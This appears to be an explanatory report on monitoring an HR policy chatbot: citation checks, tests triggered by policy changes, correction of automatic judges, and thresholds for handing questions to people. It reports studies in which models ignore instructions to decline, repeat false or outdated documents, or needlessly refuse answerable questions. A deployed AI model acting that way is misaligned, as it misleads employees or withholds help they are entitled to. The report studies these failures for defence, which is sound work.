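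Bloomberg later used the system for five months with more than 200 employees in several regions. Positive ratings were 28% higher, in relative terms, than for the ordinary RAG assistant. Relevance ratings rose by 19%, and 90% of users kept using the system. Kabra and colleagues caution that other factors, such as retrieval quality and interface design, may have contributed to these results. The ratings also come from employees who may not have known the right answer.

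An answer based on an outdated document can pass this check. At the example company, the model would copy the 30-day rule exactly from the old page, so the overlap would be 100% and the link would be correct. The Thoughtworks sabbatical answer would also have passed.

To catch an outdated document, software must check the document's status as well as its words. In the invented HR case in *CAGE-1*, the system records how current each source is and where the employee works, and quarantines the outdated leave page. This depends on accurate labels, because a status check will also pass the old page if nobody has marked it as replaced. Ahmed and colleagues found that favouring recent documents reduced the errors caused by outdated ones by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, but only if the dates were reliable.

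### Comparison with HR's own replies

HR staff write correct answers every day to questions that employees email them. The company can put the same questions to the chatbot and compare the replies. Unlike a citation check, this comparison can reveal rules missing from the chatbot's documents, because HR staff also use their own knowledge.

Suppose HR still answers 100 questions a week, 1% of them about parental leave. Each week there is a 63% chance that at least one is about parental leave, so the comparison would reveal the error after about 1.6 weeks on average. By then, the chatbot would have misinformed about 32 people. The comparison also takes less work than a new review, because someone has already written the correct answer.

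The main weakness of comparing the chatbot's answers with HR's replies is that employees who believe the chatbot have no reason to write to HR. The questions HR receives may therefore be more unusual than the ones the chatbot answers. HR can also be wrong, as the Navy specialist was about the disability pension. If the replies differ, at least one needs checking, but if both use the same outdated rule, they will match.

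Companies that close the HR desk lose the chance to compare the chatbot's answers with those of HR staff. Microsoft plans to remove the option of emailing its central HR address, to encourage employees to try its assistant first. However, when an employee moves from the assistant to a support worker, Microsoft passes on the chat history, so a reviewer can easily compare the assistant's answer with the worker's reply in the same record.

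HR's replies also need to be added to the chatbot's documents. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) gives an invented example in which a chatbot cannot answer a question about adoption leave. HR answers by email, but three weeks later another employee asks the same question and the chatbot still cannot answer it. Under the paper's proposal, the chatbot would send HR a short multiple-choice question and save the reply as a policy reference. This would save time, but it could turn an exception for one employee into a rule for everyone, and the saved reply could go out of date. The policy's owner should approve the reply and add it to the official page before the chatbot uses it.

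### Tests triggered by policy changes

The example company can find the parental leave error much faster if it repeats the relevant test questions whenever a policy changes. On the day the notice period rises, HR changes the approved answer in the reference test set to 60 days and runs the leave questions. The chatbot still answers 30 days, so the test fails, and HR can block questions on the subject that day. With 20 questions spread over five working days, at most about four people would get the wrong answer before the block. HR could protect those four as well by testing a copy of the chatbot before the new rule takes effect.

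Microsoft lists parental leave among the critical subjects that an employee assistant must always get right. A company should retest its chatbot whenever it decides to change a policy, as well as whenever someone updates the chatbot, because HR can change a rule without changing the chatbot, for example by announcing the new rule in an email.

The company should run the leave questions first and then the full set, because new documents can affect other answers. *RAGOps* (2025), a study of how to run RAG systems, recommends adding tests for new material while keeping the existing ones. The company should also ask each question twice before and twice after an update, so that it can distinguish the effect of the new documents from ordinary variation between answers. In the larger of Ning and Li's two tests, about 11% of answer pairs from the same collection disagreed, compared with about 21%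 of pairs from different collections.

These tests find only the problems that someone has anticipated. A supplier can change its model when no company policy has changed, so the company also needs to run the full set of tests on a fixed schedule. Connections between policies are harder to cover. At Thoughtworks, a change to the global leave policy should have triggered the test questions about sabbaticals, but only someone who knew that both policies applied would have linked them.

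The table compares the checks using the example company's old leave page and a loss of $500 per wrong answer.

| Check | Average time to find the error | People misinformed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 50 answers a week | 2.5 weeks | 50 | $25,000 |
| One answer a week on each of 40 subjects | 1 week | 20 | $10,000 |
| Citation check on every answer | Never | 20 more each week | $10,000 a week |
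| Comparison with 100 HR replies a week | 1.6 weeks | 32 | $16,000 |
| Test on the day the policy changes | Same day | Up to 4 | Up to $2,000 |

The citation check would do better against an invented link, which a test triggered by a policy change would probably miss.

### Correcting an automatic judge

Marking all 2,000 answers by hand would take about 167 hours a week, so many developers use a second language model as a judge. The judge passes some wrong answers and flags some correct ones. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong answers it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct answers it passes.

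The share of answers it flags therefore combines real errors and false alarms:

flagged share = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the true error rate:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 120 of 2,000 answers, or 6%, and has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The true error rate is (0.06 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.01 ÷ 0.75, which is about 1.3%. About 21 of the flagged answers are wrong and 99 are false alarms. The judge also misses about five wrong answers. Without the correction, the company would believe the chatbot's error rate was three times the break-even rate of 2% and might suspend a chatbot worth keeping.

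*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978. The paper applies it to the share of correct answers, but the algebra is the same. Estimating sensitivity and specificity requires a calibration set, which is a set of answers that both people and the judge have marked.

When errors are rare, small mistakes in these estimates change the result a lot. The true rate would be zero if the judge's specificity were 0.94 instead of 0.95, and 2.6%, above the break-even point, if it were 0.96. With 200 correct answers in the calibration set, Lee and colleagues' formula gives the corrected rate a standard error, or typical chance error, of about 2 percentage points. If people marked 200 randomly chosen answers instead, the standard error would be only about 0.8 points.

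Lee and colleagues found that a corrected judge has the greatest advantage over human marking when about half the answers are wrong, an error rate far too high for a policy chatbot. The example company should therefore use human marking to estimate its error rate and the judge to choose suspicious answers for people to read. Reviewing the 120 flagged answers would take ten hours and find about 21 errors, while reviewing 120 random answers would find one or two.

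The correction also fails if the judge cannot detect a certain kind of error. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 answers are wrong, 20 of them because of the old leave page. A judge that only compares answers with their sources would pass those 20. If its sensitivity to the other 20 errors were unchanged, it would flag 16 of them and 98 correct answers, or 5.7% of all answers. The formula would then give an error rate of 0.9%, less than half the real 2%.

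### How reliable automatic judges are

Judges work best when they have an approved answer to compare with. In *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026), three people marked 2,500 answers to questions about retail data. The judge's agreement with them was 0.96, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The researchers attribute this to the clear reference answers. COPAL's judge also agreed with people much more often when it had a list of what each answer must include and avoid.

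Recent models can also be good at checking whether a source supports a statement. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) tested this on claims from public AI search tools. In one sample, a person identified 46 unsupported claims and 55 supported ones. Gemini 3 Flash caught all the unsupported claims and GPT-5.2 missed one, while the models wrongly flagged only three to five of the supported claims. A second person marked another sample, in which GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the person had accepted. The two people agreed on only 88% of the claims they both marked, so some of the disagreement with GPT-5.2 may reflect different standards.

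Automatic judges did less well in other studies. In *RAG-TESTER* (2026), an automatic testing system, about a fifth of the failures the judge flagged were false alarms. *The RAT* (2026) found that GPT-4o mini, an older model, accepted too many bad results, which made RAG systems look better than they were. At Bloomberg, Kabra and colleagues used a language model to judge whether passages were relevant to employees' questions. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.3 with those of human experts, where 1 would be perfect, probably because the subject was so specialised.

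A judge is therefore more dependable for marking a reference test set than for checking everyday answers, because there are no approved answers to compare those with. Rao and colleagues say that the lack of reliable reference answers makes monitoring harder, and that how to balance automatic and human checks is an open question.

Even a good judge needs a large calibration set. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the same correction when GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. On 164 pairs that people had also classified, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968. The specificity was based on only 94 of those pairs, so one more mistake would have lowered it by about a percentage point. A difference of that size would matter little for a common problem, but it could determine whether the example company's chatbot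 appeared to be above or below break-even.

The company also needs a new calibration set when it changes the chatbot's language model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judges by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the denominator of the correction formula, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on one model's answers but only 0.09 on another's. In one comparison that used the same calibration for both models, the corrected results ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. A company that reused its old calibration after an upgrade could therefore keep the worse chatbot.

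## When the chatbot should pass a question to a person

Monitoring finds wrong answers after employees have received them. A hand-off, in which the chatbot passes a question to a person who can answer it, can prevent some of those answers. The chatbot should hand off a question when it is too likely to be wrong, or when the subject is so consequential that a person should deal with it regardless of the chatbot's confidence.

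### How sure the chatbot must be

Suppose the chatbot has a probability *p* of answering a question correctly, and a materially wrong answer costs *h*. Answering then loses (1 − *p*) × *h* on average. Passing the question to a person costs *c*, mostly in staff time. If that person always gives the right answer, the chatbot should answer only when

(1 − *p*) × *h* < *c*, or *p* > 1 − *c* ÷ *h*

At the example company, a human answer costs $10 and an error costs $500, so the chatbot should answer only when it is at least 98% likely to be right. If an error cost only $20, this threshold would be 50%. If an error cost $500 but HR staff also got 1% of questions materially wrong, the threshold would be 97%.

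The chatbot as a whole also breaks even at 98% accuracy, but the hand-off threshold applies to each question separately. Suppose the chatbot is 85% likely to be right on each of 100 of its 2,000 weekly questions. Passing those 100 to HR would cost $1,000 and prevent about 15 errors that would have cost $7,500.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) derives the same rule from a scoring system. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *k* points and declining scores 0, so the chatbot should answer only if its probability of being right is at least *k* ÷ (*k* + 1). At the example company, a correct answer gains $10 and a wrong one loses a net $490, so *k* is 49 and the threshold is 49 ÷ 50, or 98% again. Ordinary accuracy scores deduct nothing for a wrong answer (*k* = 0), which rewards guessing at any level of confidence. An employer creates the same incentive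 if it judges its chatbot by how many questions never reach HR.

### Subjects that always need a person

The threshold is useful only if someone can estimate *p* precisely enough. When an error costs $50,000, the chatbot's answer needs to be at least 99.98% likely to be right. An answer that is 99.9% likely to be right carries an expected loss of $50, five times the cost of asking a person. No current measure of confidence can reliably distinguish 99.9% from 99.98%.

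The company should therefore list subjects that always go to a person, however confident the chatbot is. The list should include sharing customer data, dismissal, harassment complaints and anything that could affect an employee's right to work in the country. If these subjects made up 5% of questions, HR would receive 100 a week, which would take about 17 hours at ten minutes each.

Requests for a decision also need a person, because whether a manager will grant an exception cannot be determined from a document. In the invented HR case in *CAGE-1*, the assistant explains the approved leave rule and passes on only the request for an exception. This is better than handing over the whole conversation, because the employee still gets the part of the answer that is certain.

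### Ways to measure confidence

For all other subjects, the chatbot needs a way to detect when its evidence is too weak. The easiest way is to ask the model how confident it is. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Sufficient Context* by asking the model for the two most likely answers to each question and the probability of each.

The company can also have the model answer the same question several times. If it gives a notice period of 30 days in 11 replies and 60 days in nine, the company should not rely on either. In a more elaborate version, Joren and colleagues had a model write 20 answers to each question and then assess five times whether the answer was correct. This costs far more than a single reply, and they considered it too expensive for the commercial models they tested.

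Methods that start from the model's answer may reveal little about the documents behind it. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) tested four of them on questions about invented news, which the models could not have learned in training. The methods ranked passages that could answer a question above passages that could not only 50.3% to 52.0% of the time, where chance is 50%. An employer's internal rules are usually missing from a model's training too, so this is a strong reason not to rely on such methods alone.

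A third approach, from Joren and colleagues, is to check the retrieved passages before the model answers. They call a set of passages sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definite answer. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory passages fail. The check needs only the question and the passages, so it works without a known correct answer. The best model they tried, Gemini 1.5 Pro with one worked example in its instructions, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases.

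A page about birth parents should fail this check when an employee asks about adoption leave. The check is less helpful when the missing information is about the employee. Suppose someone asks how much carer's leave they can take but doesn't say where they work, and the chatbot retrieves the rules for both London and Dublin. Those passages are sufficient under the researchers' definition because they answer either version of the question, but the chatbot still has to ask where the employee works.

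Declining every time the check fails would also discard some good answers. Joren and colleagues found that leading models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly despite insufficient passages, mostly because they had learned the answers in training. Some questions also had only two possible answers, so a guess had an even chance of being right. The researchers combined the check with the language model's stated or repeated confidence in a simple statistical model that predicted errors. Among the questions answered, this raised the share answered correctly by 2% to 10%. A strict check would discard fewer good answers from a staff chatbot, because its model has rarely learned the employer's rules in training.

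### Wrong answers and needless refusals

Products that look equally accurate can differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. Do Rosario and colleagues gave three commercial RAG systems the same 1,000 documents and 1,000 questions about public facts. When the systems answered, they were right 97% to 98% of the time. The documents did not contain the answers to 18 questions, which the researchers asked three times each. CustomGPT.ai's system answered these 16.7% of the time, OpenAI's 22.2% and Google's 98.1%.

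The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, though OpenAI's system ranked first on their overall score. Eighteen questions are too few to separate the two lowest rates, but the result for Google's system is harder to dismiss. It answered 53 times out of 54 despite an instruction to decline when the documents did not help. In 33 cases its answer was factually correct, presumably because the model had learned it in training. An ordinary accuracy test would have counted those answers as successes, but the same behaviour in a policy chatbot would produce invented rules.

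*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on the video game Minecraft, a subject where new facts keep appearing. The models could search a March 2025 copy of the game's wiki, but 300 of the 1,000 questions concerned features added to the wiki only later. The models correctly responded that they lacked the answer to 17.1% of these 300 questions when given no documents, and to 56.4% when given five retrieved passages.

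Many of the other replies denied that the new feature existed. One model, when asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, answered that it would give none because the game had no such item. A policy chatbot could make the same mistake about a benefit the company announced last week, and an employee might never claim it.

The two academic studies' figures cover different sets of questions, which may explain why the studies appear to disagree about retrieval. In Joren and colleagues' tests, models declined less often once they had documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, declined 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Those percentages cover all questions, including many that the documents allowed the model to answer, whereas Thakur and colleagues' figure covers only questions that the models should have declined.

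Extra searching can make a chatbot less likely to decline questions that its documents don't answer. When Thakur and colleagues let models search up to two more times, correct abstention fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. In one case, a model declined a question about an unfamiliar creature, then found a passage about a similar one and answered from that. Adding both question rewriting and reranking lowered correct abstention in all 12 models tested. An employer that adds such steps to improve its chatbot's answers should therefore retest it on questions that its documents don't answer.

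Buying a newer or larger model may not help, since Thakur and colleagues found no significant link between a model's size or release date and whether it correctly declined to answer. After special training, one small model declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7%, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) also found that some models declined to answer even when the documents were sufficient, at rates that varied considerably between models.

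A needless hand-off costs much less than a serious error. At the example company, a hand-off costs $10 and an error $500, so the company should accept up to 49 needless hand-offs to prevent one wrong answer. If an error cost $20, it should accept only one. Staff time may limit hand-offs more than money does. The specially trained model declined 56.4% of answerable questions. If the company's chatbot declined that share of all questions, it would send HR 1,128 a week, which would take 188 hours to answer.

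### Why an outdated page gets through

None of these methods would stop the chatbot from answering with the old parental leave rule. The old page clearly states that employees must give 30 days' notice, so it passes a sufficiency check. Joren and colleagues deliberately defined sufficiency so that passages containing a wrong answer can qualify, because a working chatbot has no correct answer to compare them with. The model would probably report high confidence, and 20 repeated answers would all give 30 days.

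Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, compared how three small models handle missing and false evidence when answering general-knowledge questions. When Setiawan removed the useful passages and told the models to decline if the information was insufficient, they answered no more than 1% of the questions. When one passage clearly supported a wrong answer, they answered 41.6%, and most of those answers repeated the false information.

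Setiawan also compared different instructions and checks:

| Instruction or check | Questions answered with a false passage | Questions answered with good passages |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of declining | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Decline if the information is insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Reason about sufficiency, then decide | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Compare the answer with one from the model's memory | 13.3% | 33.4% |
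| Compare the passages with the answer from memory | 14.0% | 54.7% |

The comparisons with memory prevented the most errors but also blocked many good answers. They would help a policy chatbot even less, because they work only if the model has a confident answer without the documents. One model lacked such an answer for 95% of the questions in one set, and comparing answers there reduced its responses to false passages only from 13.6% to 13.0%. A model with no memory of an employer's notice period would have the same problem.

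The models in that experiment were small, but stronger ones have the same weakness. Ahmed and colleagues found that a single outdated document overturned 74 of 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right without it. In a separate experiment, some models identified a document as possibly out of date and followed it anyway.

A safer design removes superseded pages before they reach the model. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese system that does this. Staff use it internally, but to answer the public's questions about government rules rather than company policy. The software records each document's issuer, dates, region and replacements. It then excludes documents that are no longer in force or do not apply to the person asking, and checks whether the remaining evidence is sufficient. If not, it declines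 to answer and lists the missing information.

The system scored 97.7 on 200 questions about a collection of some 73,000 documents, and a standard hosted search service scored 88.1. The filter may not explain the whole gap, because the two systems also used different search software and language models. Wang and colleagues also work for the companies behind the system with the filter. Every question had a source document in the collection, so the test provides little evidence of how well the system declines questions it can't answer from the collection. The filter also depends on accurate records, as does any check of a document's status.

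### What a working hand-off needs

A chatbot that replies "please contact HR" has not passed the question to anyone. Employees must still find the right person and explain the problem again, and some will give up or guess.

Each policy needs a named owner who receives the questions about it, and a deputy for when the owner is away. A question that involves several policies should go to one owner, who consults the others. Otherwise the employee may receive partial answers and have to combine them, which the chatbot could not do reliably.

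How quickly a person replies should depend on the employee's deadline. An employee who asks on 14 June about leave from 1 September has until 3 July to apply, so a reply within two days is fine. Someone who asks about the same leave on 2 July needs an answer by the next day. The chatbot can ask when the leave starts and mark the question as urgent if the deadline is close. It can also give a holding reply that HR has approved, such as advice to submit the request now and correct it later.

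The owner should receive the conversation, the passages the chatbot found and the reason for the hand-off. An owner who sees that the chatbot retrieved an outdated page can escalate the incident as well as answer the employee. If the conversation mentions something sensitive, such as an illness, the employee should be able to see what HR will receive before the chatbot sends it.

Finally, the approved reply has to be added to the source document, or the chatbot will hand off the same question again. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* gives an invented example about adoption leave, in which software arranges this by saving HR's answer to a multiple-choice question. CHAP is a draft design with sample code from the company Brightbeam AI, not a deployed tool, so the example doesn't show how well the method works in practice.

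In the example, a 500-person organisation has a chatbot that answers about 70% of employees' questions adequately. When an employee asks whether adoptive parents qualify for parental leave, the chatbot offers the HR team three possible replies: treat adoption the same as birth, treat it differently, or decide case by case. If nobody replies by the deadline, "case by case" applies. An HR officer chooses "the same" in 30 seconds.

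The default is sensible because it is the most cautious of the three replies, and because the sample code saves only answers that a person has given, so a missed deadline cannot create a new rule. Other details would need work before an employer used the design. The question goes to a group, whose members might each leave it to someone else. The deadline is 5 p.m. on 17 May 2026, which is a Sunday. The saved entry contains the type of question, the policy and the chosen reply, but no review date. Thirty seconds is also very little time to settle a rule for 500 people.

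### Approving answers before anyone uses them

A stricter arrangement requires a person to approve each answer before anyone relies on it. Citizens Advice, a charity network in England and Wales, tried this with Caddy, an assistant it developed with the British government's AI incubator. Caddy is an internal tool for advisers, but it answers questions about subjects like benefits, debt and energy bills, not company policy.

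Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes how the charity's advisers use an AI tool called Caddy. An adviser types a client's question, and Caddy drafts an answer from the government's website and the charity's own guidance. A supervisor edits the draft if needed, then approves or rejects it. The adviser receives the answer only after it is approved, and then explains it to the client. *Introducing Caddy*, the tool's documentation, recommends it for workplaces where experienced staff can verify the answers.

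According to the government's project page, *Caddy*, a randomised trial found 80% of the drafts good enough to use without revision. Answers took about four minutes, including the supervisor's check. Stanford Law School says they previously took ten. Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely to report confidence in their advice and 1.5 times as likely to resolve the client's problem.

The 80% measures supervisors' approval, though Stanford Law School treats it as the share of correct answers. A supervisor might reject a correct draft because it was unclear, or approve a wrong one that looked plausible. Neither account reports how many approved answers later turned out to be wrong, the figure an employer would most need.

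Other employers may not save the same time. Trainee advisers already took difficult questions to their supervisors, so approving a draft replaced slower work. At the example company, employees get answers directly from the chatbot, so approval would add work. If an HR officer needs two minutes to check an answer, at $1 a minute, checking all 2,000 weekly answers would take 67 hours and cost $4,000. If officers also rewrote a fifth of the answers at $10 each, the weekly total would be 133 hours and $8,000. They would have to catch 16 of the 40 weekly errors to cover that cost.

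An officer who knows the current rules and reviews every draft answer might well catch errors that confidence measures miss. But reviewers who see 98 correct drafts in every 100 may stop reading closely. Employees would also wait minutes or hours for answers that now take seconds.

Waiting for a supervisor's approval was a problem at Citizens Advice. Some advisers wanted to use low-risk answers without it, and the team considered allowing this for experienced staff. The team also planned a collection of vetted answers that would need no further review. A later government page, *Building better frontline services*, reports that more than 40 local offices use Caddy and that it sends answers for human checks "when needed". The earlier page stated that advisers and supervisors would always review answers, and the newer one does not explain which answers now skip the check.

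For most employers, it makes more sense to have a person approve the chatbot's answers on a few subjects than to have every answer approved. If an error on a subject costs $5,000, an answer needs a 99.8% chance of being right before the chatbot sends it unchecked, and that is very hard to establish by testing. With 20 questions a week on that subject, an officer could check every draft in 40 minutes. If 1% of the drafts were wrong, the expected loss would average $50 per draft, so a $2 check would pay for itself even if the officer caught only one error in 25.
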